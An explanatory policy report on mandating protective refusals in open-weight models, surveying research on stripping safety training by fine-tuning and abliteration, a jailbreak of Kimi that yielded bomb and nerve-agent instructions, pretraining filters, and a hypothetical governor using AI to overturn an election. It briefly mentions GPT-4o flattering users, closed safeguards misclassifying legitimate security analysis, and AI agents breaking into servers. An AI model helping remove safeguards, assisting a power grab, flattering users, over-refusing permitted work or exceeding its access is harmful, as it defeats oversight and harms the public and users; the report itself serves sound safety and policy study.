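# Enforcing legally required AI safety behavior on open-weight models and their modified versions

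## What would it mean to mandate a disposition in an open-weight model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (the numbers that determine its output) are available for anyone to download, run and change. OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Moonshot have all released such models. Developers usually train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with building a weapon, and a legislature could require some of these refusals by law. However, anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses. Whether a legal requirement can still achieve anything after that depends on what the law requires and who must comply.

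The models in question are mostly language models, the systems behind chatbots. They turn text into an answer using billions of numbers called weights, which a training program has adjusted step by step on a very large body of text. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes the weights from the training data and code, and notes that developers often publish the weights while withholding the rest. It therefore avoids the term "open source", which in software implies much more than published weights. An outsider who lacks the training data cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but doesn't need to, because the weights already contain the result of the expensive training and changing them costs little.

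The usual way to change a model's weights is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical records so that it writes better discharge letters. The result is called a derivative. People also make derivatives by editing weights directly or by merging two models. Some makers create derivatives to remove the safety behavior, and they advertise these stripped models as "uncensored" or "abliterated". The second term combines "ablation" and "obliteration", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

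Stripping alters a model's weights, so everyone who copies the altered file gets the change. Jailbreaking means wording the input so that an unaltered model drops its refusals, and the next person has to repeat it. The security company Mindgard took a week to jailbreak Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 by interfering with the standing instructions that govern how the model responds, and CBS News reports that the model then explained how to make bombs and nerve agents.

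### Dispositions, capabilities and the governor who lost

A model's capabilities are what it can do, and its dispositions are what it tends to do or refuse. A model that has learned election law can use the same knowledge to draft a petition for a recount or a pretext for discarding valid ballots. Whether it writes the pretext when asked depends on its disposition. Stripping removes the tendency to refuse and is meant to leave the ability intact, which is why some people find stripped models useful.

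An inspector also can't look up a disposition in a model's code, as they could a rule that a programmer had typed in. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) contrast older proposals, which would have hard-coded a small set of legal rules into software, with present models, which can read and apply rules in ordinary language. Training makes such a model more likely to refuse a certain kind of request, and the only practical way to find out how likely is to send it many such requests and count the refusals. A law that mandates a disposition therefore has to define it through a test. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a test of this kind, an evaluation before deployment with a minimum score.

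The dispositions at issue here are protective, meaning that the model refuses to help anyone take away people's collective control. Suppose a governor who has lost an election asks his office's model to invent grounds for throwing out the ballots of two hostile counties, and then to draft orders for the state police to keep his successor out of the building. A model with a protective disposition refuses both requests, even though the governor is its authorized user and the state may own the machine it runs on. It would still help him ask for a recount, because the law gives him that right.

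The case would be harder if, for example, both candidates claimed victory before the courts had ruled. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion from the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* that in a genuine constitutional crisis, AI systems could follow their best interpretation of the law or leave the crisis to humans. Withdrawing is not neutral if the model does most of the office's work. Still, the governor's request is a clear case, and a mandate could start with those.

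Most of the evidence on how people remove refusals concerns ordinary harmful requests, for weapons, malware or drugs. Applying it to the governor's case is a plausible inference, since both kinds of refusal are tendencies trained into the same weights.

### Why some authors want models that refuse their owners

Rulers have always depended on people who might refuse to cooperate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence, more than elections alone, keeps states tied to their citizens' interests. Officials use discretion when they apply the law, soldiers and police can refuse orders, and even a totalitarian state needs humans to staff its security services. If AI systems took over this work, the tie would weaken. Rulers would have reason to welcome the change, since a system under their control does not build its own power base or disobey them on principle.

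O'Keefe and colleagues apply the point to a deliberate seizure of power. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs the cooperation of the military, the police and the bureaucracy, and people in all three can currently refuse. They use the term "AI henchman" for a system that is loyal to its principal (the person it acts for) and treats the law only as a source of trouble for that principal. In support, they cite Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), on how a small group could use AI to seize power. One of their own examples involves a lower-level official, a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by withholding prescribed medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden for damages. If an AI system did the same in a state with strong legal immunity, he might have nobody to sue, because the relevant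 American statute allows suits only against a "person".

Their remedy is to design AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, to refuse illegal orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, describes it as making legal compliance a superordinate design objective, ranking above what the user wants. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) explain that doing what the user wants is not enough because the user may be a bad actor or indifferent to everyone else. They also explain that the constraint should come from law rather than a developer's ethics because democratically enacted law has more legitimacy, its sources are known, and courts exist to settle what it means. O'Keefe directs the institute's research, so it is not an independent source, though the proceedings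 record considerable criticism from participants.

None of this is yet a case for requiring protective dispositions in every model. O'Keefe and colleagues are firm only about high-stakes settings, especially government. For private actors, they are unsure what rules are warranted before deployment, and they warn that strict limits on who may possess powerful agents could create risks of their own. A rule about which models a government office may run would not need to regulate published weights. The argument for going further has to be that officials could get around such a rule by switching models. If the governor's official system refuses, an aide can download another one. That seems right as far as it goes, but the ease of downloading a replacement is also why open weights are such a problem for mandating dispositions.

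A model also needs a request before it can refuse, and much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues would come from many separate decisions to replace people with cheaper machines, without any plot or illegal order. They stress that people can keep losing influence even while every AI system does what its operator specified. Their four groups of remedies are measuring the loss of human influence, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening that of humans, and research on aligning whole societies. Refusals by individual models are not among the four. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes their hypothesis together with a related scenario, and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption behind accounts of this type. The protective disposition is therefore mainly a defense against people who try to take power with the help of AI, and would do much less against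 a slow loss of influence that nobody ordered.

### Who can change, see or stop the model

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers send it requests over the internet. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this episode with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI could not have reversed that release. A closed developer can also watch for misuse. When Anthropic found that people had used its closed Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts. Closed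 models can still be tampered with. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have used such services to remove safeguards, though the developer can withdraw the service.

Before releasing an open-weight model that refuses the governor, its developer can retrain it, test it, delay it or keep it closed. After release, the developer can publish an improved version, stop hosting the old one and attach license terms, which Özcan and colleagues consider hard to enforce. It cannot change or recall the copies that others have already made, and it does not learn what people do with them. Shipping the model with a separate program that filters dangerous requests does not help much either, because whoever runs the model can leave the filter off.

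Anyone who modifies the model has the same power over their copy that the developer had over the original. Most modifiers have no interest in coups, and some have good reasons to want fewer refusals. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards of leading closed models had misclassified its analysis of the attack as an attack. If a modifier removes the protective disposition, the original developer will probably find out only if the modifier publishes the modified model.

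If the modifier does publish the derivative, a redistributor may compress it to run on a cheaper computer and upload it again under another name, with whatever refusals remain. The usual destination is a model hub, a site that hosts model files for download; Hugging Face is the best known. The hub can inspect the file, its description and the account that uploaded it, and can delete its own copy, but it cannot see what happens on the computers of people who have already downloaded the file. Casper and colleagues point out that these chains of modification and redistribution often cross several jurisdictions, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable for a resulting harm.

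The model can get from the hub to the governor's aide by two routes, and enforcement depends heavily on which one. The first is through an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines and sells access. Much like a closed developer, the provider can monitor requests, add filters, cut off a customer or stop offering the model, but only for traffic through its own service. If the aide instead runs the file on an office computer, no outside company sees the request or can stop the answer.

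### Three different demands

A law could require that the disposition be present when the developer releases the model, that it survive modification, or that nobody remove it. These are separate duties, and they fail in different ways.

A release duty is the easiest to enforce because it falls on a fairly small number of companies, and a regulator can check compliance by running the published model through the test. O'Keefe and colleagues note that requirements before deployment suit developers better than civilian users, since developers are fewer and can absorb the cost. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach to open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues write that it emphasizes safeguards before release because monitoring afterwards is so difficult. A release duty secures the behavior of unmodified copies, which is useful because many people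 will use a model exactly as it comes, including perhaps most of the governor's staff. But the developer would have complied in full even if a copy without the required behavior appeared the next day, and Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

A durability duty would make the developer responsible for what happens to the disposition after release. Nobody could meet an absolute version of this duty. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so technical protection can at most make removing them laborious. An absolute duty would therefore amount to a ban on open release, and a legislature that wants such a ban should probably say so. A duty that leaves open release legal has to specify an amount of tamper resistance, meaning how much effort the disposition must withstand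 before it gives way. This amount is hard to set for protective dispositions because the people with the strongest motive to remove them may have the resources of a state, and a safeguard that stops a hobbyist may not delay a state for long.

A ban on removal applies to whoever modifies the model, and it can extend to everyone who later receives the modified version. O'Keefe and colleagues list developing, possessing, deploying and using an AI agent as activities that a duty could cover. One of their sample rules would prohibit knowingly possessing an agent that does not follow the law, subject to exceptions, and they suggest that possession could mean having the weights. Under that reading, knowingly keeping a copy of such a model's weights would be an offense. Anyone can obey a ban on removal by leaving the refusals alone, so it does not have the technical problem that the durability duty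 has. But violations are hard to detect, because the retraining can take place on a private machine in another country.

The ban would also have to address accidental weakening of safety behavior. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety behavior through ordinary fine-tuning, and standard tests often failed to detect it. Under a strict rule, the hospital with its discharge letters could be breaking the law without knowing. A rule that covers only deliberate removal would exempt the hospital but require proof of intent, which is difficult to establish unless someone advertises a file as "abliterated". Under either rule, researchers who remove safety behavior from models to study them would need an exemption.

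According to the Institute for Law & AI, penalties after the fact restrain officials less than private individuals because officials may have immunity, their employers may pay the damages, and they may be pardoned. If the governor's office removes the required disposition from the model, the governor may still control the authorities that should prosecute the removal.

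## How quickly is safety behavior removed after release?

Removing safety behavior from a small or medium-sized model can take minutes in 2026, and a stripped version of a popular model may appear within days of its release. In 2023, doing this to a large model cost researchers up to $200 and required some skill. But removal is often incomplete, and it can change a model in ways its maker did not intend. Nearly all the measurements concern ordinary harmful requests rather than ones like the governor's.

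### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models on as few as ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers. One was Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with seven billion parameters. The other was OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's own service for less than $0.20. They then sent each model 330 harmful instructions in eleven categories and had GPT-4 score the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. After training on ten examples, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50% for Llama. With fifty examples, Llama's share rose to 80%.

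The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had become more willing to follow harmful instructions in general. A second set of ten examples contained nothing harmful and only taught the models to put obedience first. It had almost the same effect, with up to 87.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses and 72.1% of Llama's receiving the worst score. Qi and colleagues tried several automatic filters, and none flagged this second set. An inspector who reads a modifier's training data may therefore find nothing wrong.

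In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed the safety training from Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, the most capable open-weight model when it was released. They used a single GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) and spent less than $200. The modified version refused 5 of 520 harmful instructions on a published benchmark. On a second benchmark, which they wrote themselves, Meta's original refused 95% of 783 questions and the modified version refused 0.6%. The modified version also scored a point higher than the original on two tests of general ability.

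Lermen and colleagues counted refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request". On their own benchmark, they also had a person read every answer and reported the higher of the two refusal counts. This is good evidence that the model had stopped refusing, but it doesn't establish that the answers would have helped a criminal. They thought the models of that time had limited potential for misuse and were more worried about later ones.

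Removal kept getting faster and cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) puts the computing time at hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. With standard methods, removing safety behavior from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. The $200 budget of Lermen and colleagues isn't fully comparable, because it also covered creating training examples, but both sums are trivial for a governor's office and for most individuals.

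Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on popular collections of harmless instructions, to test what happens when the modifier means well, like the hospital that wants better discharge letters. After one pass through one collection, the share of worst-score answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Mixing safety examples into the training data helped, but the lowest share for GPT-3.5 Turbo was still 19.7%. Fine-tuning can therefore erode safety behavior by accident, though much less than deliberate removal does.

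### Why so little work is enough

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned chemistry, law and programming, and they use far fewer examples for this. Qi and colleagues inferred from their results that this later training makes only "relatively surface-level changes", which would explain why a few more examples can reverse it.

Research on the inner workings of models has since offered a more specific reason. When a model is about to refuse a request, its internal activity differs consistently from its activity before an ordinary answer. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single pattern of activity largely controlled refusal in the models they studied. Someone who has the weights can edit them so that the pattern no longer forms, a technique called abliteration that requires no further training. Most of the model's knowledge survives the edit because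 it does not depend on the pattern. Later work suggests that refusal in some models involves several patterns.

### Minutes in 2026

By 2026, software had automated the edit. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, published in The Irish Times, describes how the Financial Times used a free tool to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The modified model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of ricin. The Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3, which answered a question about spreading chlorine gas through a crowded room.

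This is weak experimental evidence, because the newspaper published no refusal rates and did not state how many questions it had asked. It is better evidence of how little skill removal takes, since a newsroom managed it. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, says that removal used to require a senior data scientist, but anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. Schwartz sells safety testing, so he has a reason to stress the danger. But Google, which has an interest in playing it down, told the Financial Times that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

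The tool's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that he had removed the safety behavior from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The newspaper did not report checking this claim, but it is plausible. If the edit takes minutes and needs only the published weights, the delay depends mostly on how soon somebody starts.

Weidmann also has a political reason for the work, which supporters of a mandate would have to answer. He told NPR, in a report carried by WXXI News, that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, the present power structure will become permanent. He has a point about mandates that bind citizens and exempt governments. But even if a mandate covered governments too, people in government could remove a model's safety behavior as easily as Weidmann can.

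The timeline is fuller for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, although accounts of its release date disagree. Yicai's *阿里巴巴宣布开源Qwen3.8系列模型* (2026) reports that Alibaba announced the open release on the evening of Friday, August 14, and eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) gives the same date for the weights. unwire.hk's *阿里巴巴推手提電腦專用 AI 只需 17GB 記憶體 領先 Meta 模型 2.6 倍* (2026) gives Monday, August 17, which is probably a mistake.

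The date of the stripped version is less certain than the release date because it comes only from EnGenious' *Qwen 3.8 Launched Friday. By Monday, It Had No Guardrails Left* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells audits of AI systems. The post's timeline dates an independent uploader's stripped version to Saturday, August 15, one day after release, but its text puts the stripping two days after release. In the uploader's own tests, refusals on seven sets of harmful requests fell from between 64% and 99% to between 0% and 6%, with almost no change in general ability. EnGenious reports no tests of its own, so these figures depend on the word of the person who made the stripped version.

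In a 2026 pilot, Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorist use of the internet, sent requests for help with terrorism to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Two of the models were versions from public repositories that had been stripped of their safety behavior. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with 100%. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content.

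The pilot was small, at roughly 90 responses per model, and the organization graded the responses itself. It asked each question once and did not try jailbreaking, so a persistent user would probably get more out of the unmodified models than the pilot did. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the same request came with a research purpose instead of a harmful one. A governor's aide planning a coup would probably not admit that purpose, so with some models the aide might not need a stripped version.

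### Incomplete removal and damaged models

Stripped models can still refuse some harmful requests, although their makers tend to advertise that the refusals, and nothing else, have gone. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) stripped six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters in two ways, by fine-tuning and by editing the weights, and then sent them 323 harmful requests. The stripped models refused between 10% and 71% of the requests. With the more effective method for each model, the range was 10% to 35%.

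Halloran's removal of safety behavior was much less complete than that of Lermen and colleagues or the Qwen uploader. One likely reason is that he used the same recipes on all six models, whereas someone who wants to publish one good stripped model can keep adjusting the method until it works. The models also had different refusal rates at the start, and two of them refused fewer than half of the requests before he changed anything.

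The damage to general performance depended heavily on the method. Fine-tuning lowered scores on general tests by an average of 13.4%, while weight editing lowered them by 2.2%. The fine-tuned models also made up facts more often, and one Llama model's score for following instructions fell from 79.9 to 30.9. Lermen and colleagues had found no such loss after fine-tuning, so part of the damage may come from Halloran's training data, which was mostly harmless book passages.

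Removing a model's refusals may also make it worse at the tasks it agrees to do. Three of Halloran's six models gave less effective help with cyberattacks after fine-tuning than the originals had, but all six gave more effective help after weight editing. Lost performance is therefore a weak deterrent, because weight editing needs no training and harms performance less than fine-tuning does.

Editing a model's weights to remove refusals can also change decisions unrelated to refusal. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared two models, one from Google and one from Alibaba, with versions stripped of refusal behavior by a single maker. He gave them identical briefings on 60 companies listed in Warsaw and asked whether each share price would rise or fall over the following week. Over 18 weeks, the models produced 21,600 forecasts and no refusals. The stripped Google model predicted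 a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the stripped Alibaba model 7.4 points more often. Stated confidence fell slightly in the stripped Google model and rose in the stripped Alibaba model. None of the four versions showed any skill at the task, so the additional predictions of a rise did not reflect better judgment.

This is one researcher's draft about one financial task, so it can't establish a general rule, but it does undermine the claim that stripping a model changes only its refusals. Fafuła also had to discard an entire run because the stripped Google model came with an outdated template that garbled the instructions. A governor who downloaded a stripped model might get an adviser that is more optimistic as well as more obedient, though nobody knows whether a bias about share prices carries over to politics.

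Results for the largest models are harder to interpret. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), who work for a security company that wants fewer refusals, tried one standard method of removing refusals on 24 models. Two resisted it, and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 lost only some of its refusals on established tests. However, they report that public versions of Kimi K2 modified to remove refusals refuse at most 20% of harmful requests, so its size did not protect it permanently.

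Hardware is probably the bigger obstacle at that scale. According to unwire.hk, a compressed Qwen3.8-27B needs about 17 gigabytes of memory, which a high-end laptop can provide. Kimi K2 has about 37 times as many parameters, which rules out most hobbyists but not a state government or a company willing to run the stripped model for paying customers.

### Protective dispositions

None of these studies reports results for requests to take control away from the public. The nearest category is probably political campaigning, one of the eleven that Qi and colleagues tested and among the four whose refusals held up worst under harmless fine-tuning. This is only a hint, because writing campaign material is very different from keeping an elected successor out of the building. Qi and colleagues' obedience examples are more informative, because they removed refusals across many subjects without mentioning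 any harmful one. Someone who trains a model to obey would therefore not have to anticipate the governor's request.

In an experiment on political values, Nous Research, an AI lab in Texas, retrained Qwen3.8-27B to remove the Chinese government's line on matters such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors* reports that answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1% on the lab's own evaluation, and that the model kept its ability to carry out tasks. The evaluation used 803 prompts in seven categories, including democracy, according to *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The article also says the lab did not manage to remove everything. An Israeli company, Hirundo, also claims to have found a way to remove Qwen's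 political bias, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*.

Nous Research concluded that "the values in any open model are only ever one fine-tune away," but its evidence doesn't fully support that claim. The lab was testing its own product, and it said Alibaba had applied the bias late and thinly, so a disposition that a developer trained in more thoroughly might last longer. The evaluation also measured only what the model wrote about politics, and a model that praises free elections in an essay could still draft a governor's antidemocratic orders to the police. A government could also use the same retraining technique to replace a model's respect for elections with loyalty to itself, and it would have more money than a small lab like Nous.

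A protective disposition trained in the usual way could probably be removed about as easily as other refusals. It might be harder to remove, because refusing the governor takes judgment about who holds office and what the law allows, and this may depend on more of the model than refusing a bomb recipe does. To test this directly, researchers could take a model that reliably refuses to invent grounds for discarding ballots but helps with a lawful recount, try to remove its refusals by the usual methods, and count how often it still refused. At the prices above, the computing would cost a few hundred dollars at most, and writing good test cases would probably be harder.

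## Why is a refusal harder to mandate than a missing capability?

Removing a model's refusals gives the user access to knowledge the model still has. If the model never learned a subject, removing its refusals gains the user little, because somebody must first teach it the subject, which takes data and expertise. A legislature worried only about biological weapons could therefore require developers to leave certain knowledge out of their models. That option is mostly unavailable for protective dispositions, such as refusing to help a governor overturn an election, because such help draws on the same skills as ordinary office work.

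### What stripping exposes

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured models' knowledge separately from their compliance with dangerous requests. They tested ten Llama and Qwen models with up to 405 billion parameters. To measure knowledge, they used multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but cover areas of biology, chemistry and computer security close to weapons work. To measure compliance, they sent openly dangerous requests and counted how many the model fulfilled. They then removed the safeguards, for example by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and tested the models again.

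On biology, the original Llama models typically fulfilled fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while stripped versions fulfilled up to 95%. Stripping barely changed scores on the knowledge questions, which rose with model size, from about 55% correct for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

Dombrowski and colleagues combine the two measurements by multiplying the share of correct answers by the share of fulfilled requests. They define the "safety gap" as the difference in this product before and after stripping a model's refusals. If stripping raises compliance to 95% in both the smallest and the largest Llama, the product is about 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest, compared with less than 0.05 for either with its refusals intact. The gap grew with model size in both model families, and the main reason seems to be that larger models know more.

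The product is a rough measure. Random guessing would get about a quarter of the knowledge questions right, which makes small models look more dangerous than they are. The team also did not check whether the answers to the dangerous requests were correct. But the most important finding here, that models keep their knowledge after stripping, doesn't depend on the product.

### Leaving the knowledge out

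In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from ever learning dangerous material by intervening in pretraining, the long first stage of training. They targeted the biology covered by a public test of bioweapons-related knowledge, including virology and reverse genetics. The test is a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and its questions were chosen to be fairly harmless.

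The filter used a list of technical terms drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. In the stricter version, a program discarded every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final part. In a milder version, a small language model reread the flagged documents in the final part and restored about half of them. Even with this second check, filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

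O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. On questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone, the unfiltered model got 43.6% right and the mildly filtered one 33.9% (chance is 25%). When the options were hidden and the models had to rate each answer separately, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. Filtering did not seem to harm their other abilities. The mildly filtered model scored within a point of the unfiltered one on three general tests and two points higher on a fourth.

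To test how long the filtering would remain effective, the team tried to teach the models the missing biology. They fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text for 10,000 steps, each a small update to the weights. The filtering remained effective throughout, whereas earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

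The attack's ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect getting the data to be harder. The public test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to create, and someone who wanted real weapons knowledge would need texts that are harder to find and an expert to select them. Their models were also weak for their size, and a better attack might have succeeded.

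The protection failed when the missing information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions, each answerable from the summary of a biology paper, and supplied that summary with the question. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. A further safeguard added after pretraining prevented this, but combining the supplied text with fine-tuning defeated every defense the team tried. This weakness is tolerable for weapons, because a person who can find the right paper has already done part of the work.

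Some evidence suggests that filtering would also work on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. It scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology. Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models, which are also the ones where stripping out refusals exposes more danger if the training data was unfiltered. The models people now download are far larger than those tested, though, so the trend may not hold for them.

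Even when filtering works, it removes knowledge that some legitimate users need. A hospital that wants help with discharge letters could not use a model that lacks medical knowledge, and a vaccine laboratory would have trouble with one not trained on virology. These users would need another model, perhaps a closed one whose developer checks who they are.

### A virus and an election

Suppose a man with some laboratory training asks how to make an animal virus spread more easily between people. An ordinary model may be able to answer in detail but refuse. If he downloads a version with the refusals removed, he gets the answer. If the developer filtered the training data, that version will still answer, but vaguely or incorrectly. He then has to collect the literature, retrain the model on it and judge whether its new answers are correct. Someone who can do all that probably didn't need much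 help from the model.

The governor's aide, by contrast, needs a model that can read the election code, find a rule that two hostile counties may have broken, and write a petition to throw out their ballots. A short program that compares the voter roll with other records would produce names to challenge. The orders to the state police require an official tone and some knowledge of the chain of command. Someone also has to plan the sequence and write the letter that persuades a hesitant police commander.

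Each of these tasks has a lawful version. The successor's lawyers would use the same model to read the same code and answer the petition, and a county clerk would use the same program to correct the voter roll.

A developer who wanted to filter out skills such as drafting, planning and persuasion would have trouble deciding what to delete, because a model learns them from nearly everything people write, including contracts, textbooks and sermons. Virology, by contrast, comes from a small set of documents with a recognizable vocabulary. Removing enough text to make a model bad at helping with a coup would also make it bad at nearly everything else. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small part of the training data, but fails for general tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Rathi and Radford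 say they would like models to help with good prose but not with disinformation campaigns, but their experiment separated medicine from biology, which are much easier to separate.

A narrower filter could delete only election law and the history of coups. But the aide would get around it by pasting the election code into the prompt, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could readily use text supplied that way. This weakness was tolerable for weapons, but it defeats the filter here because the information is public and the aide only wanted someone to do the work.

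The narrower filter might also damage the disposition that the law is meant to secure. To refuse the governor while helping with a recount, a model has to know what a lawful recount is and how people have faked the grounds for discarding ballots. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with ordinary harmful requests. After a round of fine-tuning, a model trained only on harmless text went along with 43.8% of such requests, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on unselected text. Rathi and Radford, however, found that filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one. The two results may be compatible, since refusing every question on a topic takes little understanding of it. The governor's two requests are on the same topic, so the model must understand it well enough to tell them apart.

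The argument from general-purpose skills has an exception. Parts of a power grab do depend on precise knowledge, such as how to break into a particular make of voting machine, and a filter could remove some of that knowledge. The model could still help with the governor's paperwork. A developer could also keep the whole model less capable, so that it helped less with everything, but a rule requiring this would in effect limit which models anyone may release, and such limits need a separate argument.

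### What a regulator could verify

A regulator can check whether a model lacks certain knowledge by starting with the published weights. It asks the test questions, removes the model's refusals, fine-tunes the model for a fixed number of steps on a fixed set of documents, and asks the questions again. If the score is still low, the regulator also learns something about modified versions, since everyone who makes one starts with a model that lacks the same knowledge. The developer can support the claim by handing over the filter it used on the training data and a sample of what the filter removed.

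The check is imperfect. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, a failed attack does not prove that a better one would fail. A poor test can also make a model appear to know more than it does. On the original version of their biology test, a model with no knowledge of the subject could have scored 46% by always picking the longest answer. A legislature would still have to decide where dangerous virology ends and useful virology begins. These are familiar difficulties in testing, and a regulator could reduce them with better questions and stronger attacks.

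In the governor's case, counting refusals is enough to enforce a release duty, but it gives the regulator almost no information about derivatives. If the regulator removes the model's safeguards and repeats the test, most of the refusals will probably be gone and the model will draft as well as before. The regulator could still measure tamper resistance, but it could not certify that the model is unable to help. A model that could not write a plausible petition even without its safeguards would be a poor office assistant, and its developer would have little reason to release it.

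Refusal tests can also be falsely reassuring as models improve. In the biology tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, most intact models had low combined scores at every size, although the largest ones knew far more. If the same holds for political requests, which nobody seems to have measured, successive models could get the same passing score on a refusal test while their stripped versions became steadily more useful to the governor.

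A refusal is also harder to grade than a missing capability. A biology question has a correct answer, but a pretext for discarding ballots may look much like a petition filed in good faith. The regulator would need lawyers to write test cases in pairs, one lawful and one unlawful, and would have to mark down a model that refused both.

### Can pretraining make a disposition last?

The strongest counterargument is that refusals may be fragile only because developers add them last. If a model learned to refuse throughout pretraining, alongside grammar and arithmetic, that behavior might be as hard to remove as those skills. Two research groups have tested versions of this idea, and their results are encouraging but fall short of what a mandate would need.

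Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness and had another model rewrite the milder harmful passages with an explanation of what was wrong. One rewrite turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation between a parent and a child. They turned the worst passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, then rewrote those as short pieces of moral education.

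After ordinary safety training, all the team's models refused nearly every harmful request. They differed only after the team fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. The model pretrained on unselected text then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. Pretraining on harmless text and the rewritten passages instead lowered this to 33.6%, adding the refusal dialogues lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the moral education lowered it to 20.0%. Tagging harmful training text with warnings, and steering the model away from those tags as it writes, lowered it further to 8.4%. Whoever runs an open-weight model can switch off the steering, so 20.0% is probably the fairer figure for this purpose.

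The order of the material matters too. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of text and varied when it first appeared. In ordinary use, the safest models usually came from introducing it 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining, after a stretch of harmless text. Before any later training, the model pretrained only on harmless text was the least safe, which fits the earlier result.

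Mathematics problems test for accidental damage, not the deliberate damage the governor's aide would attempt. The closest test of a deliberate attack is by O'Brien and colleagues, who fine-tuned one of the models from the *Safety Pretraining* project on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. It was only slightly more resistant than the ordinary version. But this model's training data had been filtered for harmful text without the moral education being added, so the experiment doesn't settle whether a model given both would have withstood the attack.

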